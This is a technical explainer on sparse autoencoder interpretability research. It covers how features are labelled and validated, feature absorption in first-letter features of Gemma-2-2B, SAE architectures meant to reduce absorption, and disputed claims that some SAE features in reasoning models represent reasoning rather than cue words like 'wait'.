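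### Several labels for one feature

A feature that responds to several things may need more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that writes five labels per feature. The researchers take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread evenly over that range rather than concentrated at the highest values. They group excerpts with similar content and show a labelling model the 20 with the strongest activations from each group, with the active tokens in brackets.

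The method gave new labels to a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. These labels include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To score a label, the researchers compare the neuron's activation on text written to fit the label with its activation on ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five labels had an average AUROC of 0.85, and the average across all five was 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the labels between neurons, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.52. The drop from 0.85 shows that the best labels contain real information, but the best of five wrong labels still scores 0.65, so part of the 0.85 comes from choosing the best of five.

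For the " bank" feature, this method could produce useful labels but a misleading score. If river passages made it into the top 1%, they would probably form their own group, and the labels would include both lending and rivers. A reader might notice that the two subjects share a word. But the score, which measures how different the labels are from each other, would indicate several meanings even though the feature follows one string. River passages could also be missing from the sample, because the method ranks 512-token excerpts by average activation, which favours texts that repeat the word. A report on banking probably repeats it more often than a story about a fishing trip.

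### Descriptions that need no text

The token lists that Liu and Deng computed from the weights can also serve as feature descriptions, and they require no passages or labelling model. Each feature has one ranked list of the tokens it reads and another of the tokens it promotes.

Liu and Deng checked the lists by switching features off on the passages that activated them most. Removing a feature that met their criteria for a coherent list changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that did not. This held in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and typical changes were tens of times larger. A separate language model that was not shown their classification largely reproduced it (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

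For early layers, this may be the most direct way to expose a feature that responds to one token, since that token should rank far above the others in the input list. But it can't show whether context matters, because a feature for " bank" in every sense and one for " bank" only when it means a lender could have very similar lists.

Liu and Deng also found features that mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Switching off one of these features changed the attention pattern far more than switching off a comparable feature. Any label based on passages would leave out this effect, whether the label names a string or a meaning.

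*SAEVerbalizer* generates a feature's description from its weights. It inserts the feature's output direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can describe features it was not trained on, including features from other SAEs. This method produced the label "forever". Because the model receives only a direction, it cannot overgeneralise from passages, but it also cannot check its description against a counterexample.

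### How many counterexamples are enough

Suppose a researcher writes sentences that contain "bank" without any reference to lenders, and the feature stays silent on every one. How much that supports the label depends on the number of sentences. If the feature would wrongly respond to a fraction p of such sentences, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

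(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After thirty trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test uses five sentences, so even if the feature behaved correctly on all of them, the rate could be as high as 45%. Testing for misses requires a separate set of trials, with sentences that express the meaning without the word.

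The trials also have to be independent, and sentences that a language model generates from a single prompt often aren't. Thirty sentences about muddy river banks are close to one trial repeated 30 times. They leave "blood bank" and "a bank of switches" untested, so the limit applies only to the kind of sentence in the sample.

Testing many features creates a further problem. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary wrongly responded to 10% of their counterexamples, each would have a 4.2% chance of passing 30 trials, and about 690 would pass by luck. Stopping as soon as the results look good also makes errors more likely than the formula implies. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, offers a procedure that allows stopping at any sample size and limits the share of false discoveries across a dictionary. The procedure switches a feature off to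 test whether that feature is necessary for some behaviour. A feature that follows a string can also pass this test, so the choice of sentences matters as much as the statistics.

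## Features for the first letter of a word

A short program can check the label "words that start with S" against every token in the vocabulary, whereas testing a label like "financial institutions" requires someone to judge which sentences are about lenders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to measure how often features miss words that fit their labels. They found features that seem to detect a letter reliably but skip particular words, and traced many of these gaps to how SAEs are trained.

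### The task and the probes

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Each word was a single token made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Answering D requires information about how the token " dog" is spelled. The model does well on this task for tokens of any length.

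The researchers recorded the model's state x at " dog" and at thousands of other tokens. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and turns it into a probability:

p(starts with S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·x + b))

The probe learned its weights v and offset b from 80% of the tokens and was tested on the other 20%. Unlike an SAE, it was trained with the correct answers, so it indicates how much information about the letter a single direction in the state can provide.

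For each letter, they then chose the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to v. Usually one or two features stood out. In this test, false positives lower a feature's precision and misses lower its recall.

No GemmaScope SAE matched the probes at either width tested (about 16,000 and 65,000 features). SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with many active features tended to have the reverse. The best compromise was around 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but it varied by letter, and Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

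Feature splitting explains some of the misses. One SAE has a feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Each misses many L words, but the division is obvious from their top-activating examples. The same process replaced Bricken and colleagues' single " P" feature with several in larger dictionaries. To account for splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on a growing number of features and treated an extra feature as part of the split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

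### Why a feature for S skips " short"

Feature 6510 in a layer-3 SAE looks like a feature for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on " short", although the probe classifies that token correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, activates there instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the feature for the word activates in place of the feature for the letter.

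The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Suppose s and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, where s represents starting with S and w represents everything else about "short". The state is s at other S words and s + w at " short". An SAE with one feature for s and another for w would have both active on " short". Absorption changes this in two steps.

1. The decoder direction of the " short" feature changes from w to s + w, so this feature can rebuild the whole state by itself.
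2. The encoder weights of the S feature change from s to s − w. On other S words its activation is still (s − w)·s = 1, but on " short" it is (s − w)·(s + w) = 0.

If 25 of every 100 tokens start with S, and five of those are " short", the number of activations falls by a sixth:

| Tokens | Activations without absorption | Activations with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 other S words | 20 | 20 |
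| 5 occurrences of " short" | 10 | 5 |
| 75 words with other first letters | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. The sparsity penalty depends on the total activation rather than this count. A decoder direction of length 1 needs an activation of √2 to produce s + w, so the total falls from 30 to about 27.1, which still favours absorption. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption lets them use another feature, which can improve the reconstruction.

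Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily as more of s moves into the word's feature. This reduction is larger for more frequent words, so common words should be especially at risk if the dictionary has features for them.

They also trained SAEs on artificial states built from four known features, with the frequencies in the table. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature did not activate where the specific one was present. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, absorption was partial, and the SAE's version still activated weakly where both features were present, at 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time.

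Kim and colleagues' feature for tokens beginning with "sta" may be another case, since it skips "state" and a neighbouring feature covers that word.

### Ablation and the absorption rate

A silent feature could simply mean that the model doesn't use the letter of that word. To check, Chanin and colleagues switched features off one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter y over the other 25:

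m = g(y) − (1/25) Σ g(l)

Here g is the model's score for a letter as the next token, and the sum runs over the incorrect letters. On " short", switching off feature 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount in the probe's direction. When the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from the feature, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting the letter from a feature that people would label "short".

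To count such cases automatically, they applied four steps to each letter.

1. Find the letter's main feature, or several if it has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all those features are silent, up to 200 of them.
3. Estimate how much switching off each remaining feature would lower m.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

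The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern by layer. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some the researchers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter's direction. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so switching off features at the word has little effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adapted the measure to cover all layers and both of the omitted cases.

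Some misses have other causes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a feature for "s" that missed 682 test tokens and had a recall of 0.77. A feature for "st" was active in its place, which is absorption. But a miss counts as absorption only if another feature is active instead, and across SAEs the miss rate correlated only weakly with the absorption rate (0.15). A typical absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the main feature missed, so finding one explains few of the misses.

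### Whether spelling is a special case

Readers asked the researchers whether absorption would occur outside spelling, which is an odd thing for a language model to know. They replied that they expected it wherever a common, general feature occurs together with rarer, specific ones. For example, a feature for nouns might not activate on "dogs". The calculation above supports this, because it requires only that the specific feature nearly always occurs with the general one, whether or not s is a letter.

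*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

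Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran the broadest test in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measuring absorption in GPT-2 Small for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. In three SAE designs with 120 active features, absorption occurred in 25% to 30% of cases, meaning that a family's main features were inactive while another feature supplied much of the family's direction. The same designs had similar rates for first letters (21% to 35%), so spelling does not appear to be unusual. Most members of these families are single words, though, so the results may differ for a general feature whose specific cases are not tied to words.

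A strong enough sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, leaving a general feature and no specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this outcome, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" share one direction for fruit. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each with a component of size α that the shared direction can't rebuild, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost kλ, while the shared one costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

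λ > α²k/(k − 1)

In that case the label "fruit" would have no gaps, but the SAE would no longer distinguish apples from pears.

### SAE designs that reduce absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, trains several dictionaries at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the state without help from the rest, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full 65,536. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

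L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S feature but not the " short" feature. Its error on " short" is ‖w‖² = 1 if the S feature is active and ‖s + w‖² = 2 if it is inactive. The S feature's failure to activate on " short" therefore increases this dictionary's error, whereas it doesn't increase the error of an ordinary SAE.

On Gemma-2-2B with 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the states, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues also found that it had the least absorption of seven designs on that model.

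The results on GPT-2 are quite different. Dalili and Mahdavi compared designs with 24,576 decoder directions each, and added their own, SASA, which puts directions in groups of six and turns each group on or off as a whole. A group can then represent both "weekday" and which weekday it is. The table gives the share of cases in which the main features did not activate at all and another feature activated in their place.

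| Design | First letters, 60 active | First letters, 120 active | First letters, 240 active | Concept families, 120 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 19.3% | 35.0% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| SASA | 16.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 10.9% |

Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption than BatchTopK SAEs at every setting. In both designs, absorption rose with the number of active features, whereas Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs. The comparisons differ in language model, layer and dictionary width, any of which might affect absorption, so a low rate on Gemma does not guarantee a low rate on another model.

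SASA did best in three of the four columns, but it reconstructed the states slightly less well, and its labels scored 83%, compared with 86% to 88% for the others. Its advantage on concept families also comes partly from the scoring method, which treats a whole SASA group as one unit but scores the other designs feature by feature. The first-letter test scores single directions for every design.

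*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also supports Matryoshka SAEs, which were best at recovering the known features in its artificial data despite poor reconstruction. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of the tests that had favoured the design on Gemma were unreliable, because scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. That audit did not cover the absorption measure.

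According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the design can also cause a different error, in which its general features mix in parts of the specific ones. A small dictionary with no feature for " short" can reduce its average error by tilting the S feature's direction slightly towards w, so the feature no longer represents the letter alone.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, blame absorption on penalties computed one token at a time. They add a penalty computed over a batch of tokens. For two features with similar directions, it sums each feature's squared activations over the batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two roots. In the 100-token example, this gives √25 + √5 = 7.24 without absorption and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with it, so absorption now has the higher penalty. But the penalty is lowest, at about 7.07, when roughly a third of s has moved into the word's feature, so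 in this example it discourages full absorption but still favours partial absorption. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is conditional, and found that the condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs.

### Misses that the top examples can't show

Top-activating examples don't reveal an absorbed word, because the feature's activation on it is zero. Taking examples from the whole range of activations doesn't help either. The labelling model receives many S words marked as active and outputs "words starting with S", which fits all of them. If the feature doesn't activate on 5% of S words, a test on 30 different S words has a 21% chance of including none of those exceptions.

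Absorption also makes it harder to tell from a feature's misses whether it follows a string. A feature may miss "credit union" because it responds only to " bank", or because it represents lenders in general but a more specific feature has absorbed that case. To tell these apart, a researcher can check whether the feature responds to many other wordings, and whether another feature supplies the missing direction on the words it skips.

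The label of the absorbing feature is also incomplete. "The word 'short'" correctly describes what activates feature 1085 but omits the feature's effect on spelling. Switching off the S feature to remove information about the letter would leave that information in place for " short". Chanin and colleagues saw uneven results of this kind when they tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's feature and activating another's. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

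A researcher can find the tokens that a first-letter feature misses by running the whole vocabulary through the SAE. No comparable list of inputs exists for a label such as "deception", so when a feature with that kind of label does not activate, this is much weaker evidence that the meaning is absent.

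## Features said to represent reasoning

Reasoning has no complete list of inputs either, so researchers looking for reasoning features usually rely on words as a visible sign of it. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers at AIRI, a Moscow research institute, note that such models often write "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however". A feature that is active around these words could represent doubt about the last step, or it could just follow the words.

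### Ten words and 46 features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed claim to have found reasoning features, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. To build a list of reasoning words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, and ranked words by how much more often DeepSeek-R1 used them. They removed words that are common in books and picked ten from the rest, guided by linguistic research and reading the model's chains of thought.

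They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and scored each feature i:

ReasonScoreᵢ = Rᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − Nᵢ

Rᵢ is the feature's share of the SAE's average activation in the window from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. Nᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is an entropy between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a low score. But a feature that follows all ten strings scores as high as one that represents doubt.

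Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest scores, read each one's activations, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They left out the others mainly because the activation patterns were ambiguous.

Other researchers have made similar claims using different methods. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of "CoT-reasoning features" from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one, and reported that this made the answer more probable. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects features that raise the probability of keywords for a reasoning strategy, which excludes over 99% of features, and then ranks the selected ones by how well they control the model. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) goes further and calls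 each direction in its SAE a "reasoning vector".

### Evidence from steering and from fine-tuning

Galichin and colleagues tested their 46 features by steering the model with each one, adding the feature's direction to the model's state at twice the feature's maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened the model's output, on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows three of these ten features. Accuracy is for the majority answer of four attempts.

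| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

Six of the seven features for which the researchers list results improved all three scores, which would be surprising if steering had no effect. But the individual gains are small: the largest on AIME is four problems, and the others are one or two. The MATH-500 gains are also partly due to selection, since the researchers used that test to choose the features. They emphasise longer reasoning, but that doesn't explain the best result, which came from feature 61104, because this feature made answers slightly shorter on all three tests.

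Even a large gain in accuracy would not show whether a feature follows words or reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on AIME-style problems just by substituting "wait" for the marker that ends a model's thinking. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could have the same effect.

The fine-tuning results are harder to explain as responses to words alone. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with general web text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. They counted a feature as present in the new SAE if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature.

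| Model and text used for the SAE | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, general text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, general text | 0% |
| Ordinary model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The ordinary model receives the same tokens when it reads a chain of thought, so a feature that follows the string "wait" should appear in the third row. It usually doesn't, which suggests that reasoning training added something to the model's states. What it added could still be tied to the word. For instance, the reasoning model may have learned what tends to come after "wait" in its own output, which could rotate the direction for that token far enough to miss the 0.7 limit. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overlook a feature whose direction has rotated. The last row is also closest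 to the conditions in which they first found the features, so many unrelated features might reappear there too.

### Three conditions for a reasoning feature

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) count deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning, among other processes, as reasoning. They set three requirements for calling a feature a reasoning feature.

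- Specificity: the feature is reliably active on reasoning in many subjects, and much less active on other text.
- No spurious correlation: it stays silent on text that has phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider" but no reasoning.
- Invariance: it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style or vocabulary.

In the terms used so far, the second condition rules out false positives caused by wording, and the third rules out misses.

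To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages from each of two collections of chains of thought. One, s1K, contains difficult mathematics problems, and the other, General Inquiry, covers everyday and scientific questions. For comparison they used 1,000 passages of general text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and computed Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the spread within the groups:

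d = (ā_R − ā_N) / s

Here ā_R and ā_N are the feature's average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning passages, and s is the pooled standard deviation. If the activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 means a random reasoning passage activates the feature more strongly than a random non-reasoning passage about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. The 100 features with the highest d in each setting became the candidates, and their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

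A feature for reasoning in general should do well on both collections. But in the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32. This suggests that many candidates follow the subject or style of one collection.

The passages may have contributed to this, since each was only 64 tokens long. In the first 64 tokens of a chain of thought, a model usually restates the problem and announces a plan. If Ma and colleagues kept the beginning of each text, as their description of truncation suggests, the selection would favour features for opening phrases over features for later steps, such as noticing a mistake.

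The candidates also aren't the same as Galichin and colleagues' 46 features. Ma and colleagues used that team's SAE for one of their models, but they chose features by contrast with general text, not by ReasonScore, so their results are only indirect evidence about those 46.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. Suppose the state during reasoning is

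h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The part b·g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other, with an average squared length of b². Suppose also that the SAE already has a perfect feature for every direction.

As in the calculation for the senses of "space", the sparsity penalty λ reduces each component by λ/2, and a component smaller than that gets no activation. The cue is a single component of size a, so it loses only λ/2. The varied part has the same total strength however many directions it covers, so each of its components has a typical size of b/√(k − 1). With enough directions, nearly all of these components fall below λ/2 and the SAE drops them.

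The theorem puts a limit on what survives. On average, the share of the varied part's squared length that the SAE recovers is at most

2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. The table uses λ/b = 0.2. Its last column is the exact average under the same assumptions, which is well below the limit.

| Directions in the varied part | u | Limit on the share recovered | Exact share |
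|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue as strong as the whole varied part (a = b) would keep 81% of its squared length in every row. The result is weaker for TopK SAEs, where the limit is K(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1). With K = 20 and 900 directions, the SAE could still recover up to 38%.

This mechanism differs from feature absorption, since no specific feature takes over from a general one. It also depends on a strong assumption, that the varied part points in all 900 directions at once. A model might instead use one direction when it checks a sum, another when it splits a problem into cases, and so on, with only one active at a time. The active component would then have the full size b, and the SAE would keep 81% of it, the same as for the cue, even with thousands of possible directions. SAEs are designed for states of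 this second kind. The theorem shows how an SAE could lose reasoning while keeping "wait", but it doesn't establish whether language models represent reasoning in the way it assumes.

### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

The first experiment tested whether a few words were enough to activate the candidates. Ma and colleagues followed three steps for each feature.

1. They ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them, and did the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
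2. They inserted some of the top-ranked tokens into 500 passages of ordinary text, in eight ways. Four used three single tokens, placed at the start, scattered through the passage, put in place of random words, or written as a list with commas. The others used short sequences or kept tokens together with words that often precede them.
3. They computed Cohen's d between the altered and unaltered passages, and classified the feature by the largest effect among the eight.

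| Class | Cohen's d | Chance that an altered passage has the higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56%, or uncertain |

The last column again assumes bell curves of equal width. It shows that a feature can fall into the third class, weakly token-driven, even when the inserted words make a difference only slightly more than half the time.

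The abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that injection activated 45% to 90% of candidates across 22 settings. This range includes small effects and holds only for the 14 settings in the main text. With the appendices included, the range is 43% to 96%. The results also vary a good deal by model.

| Model | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|
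| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

In the 14 main settings, which cover the first three models, 23% to 66% of features show large effects, with an average of 44%. So a few words are enough to produce a strong response in a little under half of the candidate features in these settings, and in very few of those from Gemma 2.

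Taking the largest of eight effects raises these figures, but chance accounts for little of the increase. With 500 passages in each condition, chance alone moves d by about 0.06, so a feature unaffected by the inserted words would reach 0.2 in at least one of the eight trials less than 1% of the time. A more serious possibility is that inserting any words disturbs the feature. In one setting, placing tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features, and a model's states at the start of a text can be unusual. Inserting random words, or the top tokens of some other feature, would show how much of the effect is specific to the feature's own top tokens. Ma and colleagues report no such control.

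They do compare the size of the response with real reasoning in one setting, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. The average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, which they describe as parity. But a few features with very large activations dominate those averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature, injection closed only about a third of the gap. (Of the 14 main settings, this one had the fewest token-driven features.)

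### What injection can't show about meaning

Injected words also have meanings. Muchane and colleagues' marriage feature probably follows meaning, but inserting "nuptials", "betrothed" and "Shaadi" into an article about plumbing would probably activate it strongly, and the test would then classify it as token-driven. Running features like this through the whole procedure would show how often it rejects a correct label. Ma and colleagues do not report such a positive control.

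The objection is weaker for reasoning, because three words scattered through an encyclopedia article don't amount to a deduction in the way that a single word can refer to marriage. If those three words activate a feature as strongly as a proof does, the label "reasoning" is too broad. A narrower label such as "the writer is about to reconsider" could still be right, since a reader who sees "Wait" before a sentence may well expect a correction.

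### Counterexamples from a language model

A feature that passes the injection test may still respond to specific wording. Two features classed as context-dependent responded to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". The phrase is longer than any sequence in the injection test, so the test couldn't have inserted it whole.

Ma and colleagues therefore used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test context-dependent features in a second way. For each feature, they gave Gemini the top tokens and some of the passages that activated it most strongly, and Gemini proposed what pattern the feature might respond to. Gemini then wrote five passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning passages that avoided the pattern. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase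 counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold. The process stopped after three false positives and three misses, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the feature.

The researchers tested 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the 14 main settings. None passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 features from the additional models and selection methods failed.

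The examples below come from the one setting for which they published every verdict, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Feature | Pattern, according to Gemini | False positive | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | The phrase "First, I need to" | Wiping crumbs off a table after dinner | Adding 2 marbles to 7 |
| 13118 | Words such as "separately" and "individually" | Wrapping plates one at a time for a move | Working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
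| 444 | Nouns such as "process", "sentence" and "topic" | An editor marking an awkward sentence | Subtracting 27 from 100 by borrowing |
| 934 | "Then", "Next", "Initially" and similar words | Painting a room | Solving 3x + 5 = 14 |

Feature 4010 is the clearest case. According to Gemini, its activation was about 677 both on complex planning and on statements about household chores, as long as they began with the phrase. The feature does not respond to the marbles paraphrase, even though that paraphrase keeps every step of the calculation.

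Other examples are more debatable. One passage counted as a false positive for feature 14872 describes someone checking whether their car tires are properly inflated, looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tire looks low. This seems to be planning, which Ma and colleagues include in their definition of reasoning. Conversely, one "paraphrase" for feature 491 just states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. The original passages were about how to approach a question, but this sentence contains no visible reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it. Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so nothing in the procedure would have caught either problem.

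The method also checks only whether a feature makes errors, without estimating how often. In ten rounds it can try 50 passages without reasoning, and it needs only three false positives. A feature that responded correctly to 90% of such passages would still have about an 89% chance of producing at least three. Most features failed much faster, however. In a table covering 153 of the searches, 75% ended within two rounds, so at least three out of ten passages of each kind produced errors. Error rates that high are hard to reconcile with a general label like "reasoning", even after discounting some doubtful examples. Three searches ran the full ten rounds, and those features may deserve another look.

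### Two steering results that don't settle the question

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features, at the same relative strength that Galichin and colleagues had used.

| Steered feature | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |

They describe this as minimal change or slight loss, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score well below that suggests that steering damaged the output generally, perhaps often preventing the model from giving a usable answer. Adding almost any direction too strongly can do this.

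The two studies therefore conflict less directly than they appear to in their summaries. Galichin and colleagues tried several strengths and picked the most promising of 46 features, while Ma and colleagues tested three features at one strength in a different model. Ma and colleagues also don't treat their result as decisive. They argue that accuracy is a poor guide to what a feature represents, since adding the word "wait" can change accuracy too.

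### Whether "wait" is only a cue

But if writing "wait" improves a model's answers, the word may itself be one of the steps by which the model reasons. A reasoning model has to write each intermediate result as tokens to use it over a long calculation, and "wait" may be how it starts a check. A feature that raises the probability of "wait" after an error would then contribute to the model's reasoning.

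Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how a model expresses reasoning. They object to inferring the process from a feature that may follow only the wording. They also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrasting two kinds of text. Their tests do not rule out that a feature responds both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, that a model spreads the relevant information over many features, or that it represents the information in a form no single direction captures.

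A feature labelled "backtracking" can be tested on passages that contain a cue word but no backtracking, such as "Wait for the bus at the second stop", and on passages that backtrack without any of AIRI's four words, such as "The sign in line two should be negative, so the total is 14". Activity only on the second kind would be much better evidence that the feature represents backtracking than a high ReasonScore or a gain on AIME. An SAE that encodes one token at a time may not be suited to this test. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead encodes a whole reasoning step together with the steps before it, which makes it easier to look for backtracking without a cue word.

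### Choosing features by the final answer

Some researchers have stopped using words to select features. Like Ma and colleagues, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Outcome to Representation* that a feature's activity near a word such as "wait" shows only that the two occur together. For each neuron or feature, they estimate how much the chance of a correct final answer depends on its activation, adding up its influence over the whole chain of thought. They use Galichin and colleagues' method as one of the baselines, and report that their own scores approximate causal effects better than competing attribution methods.

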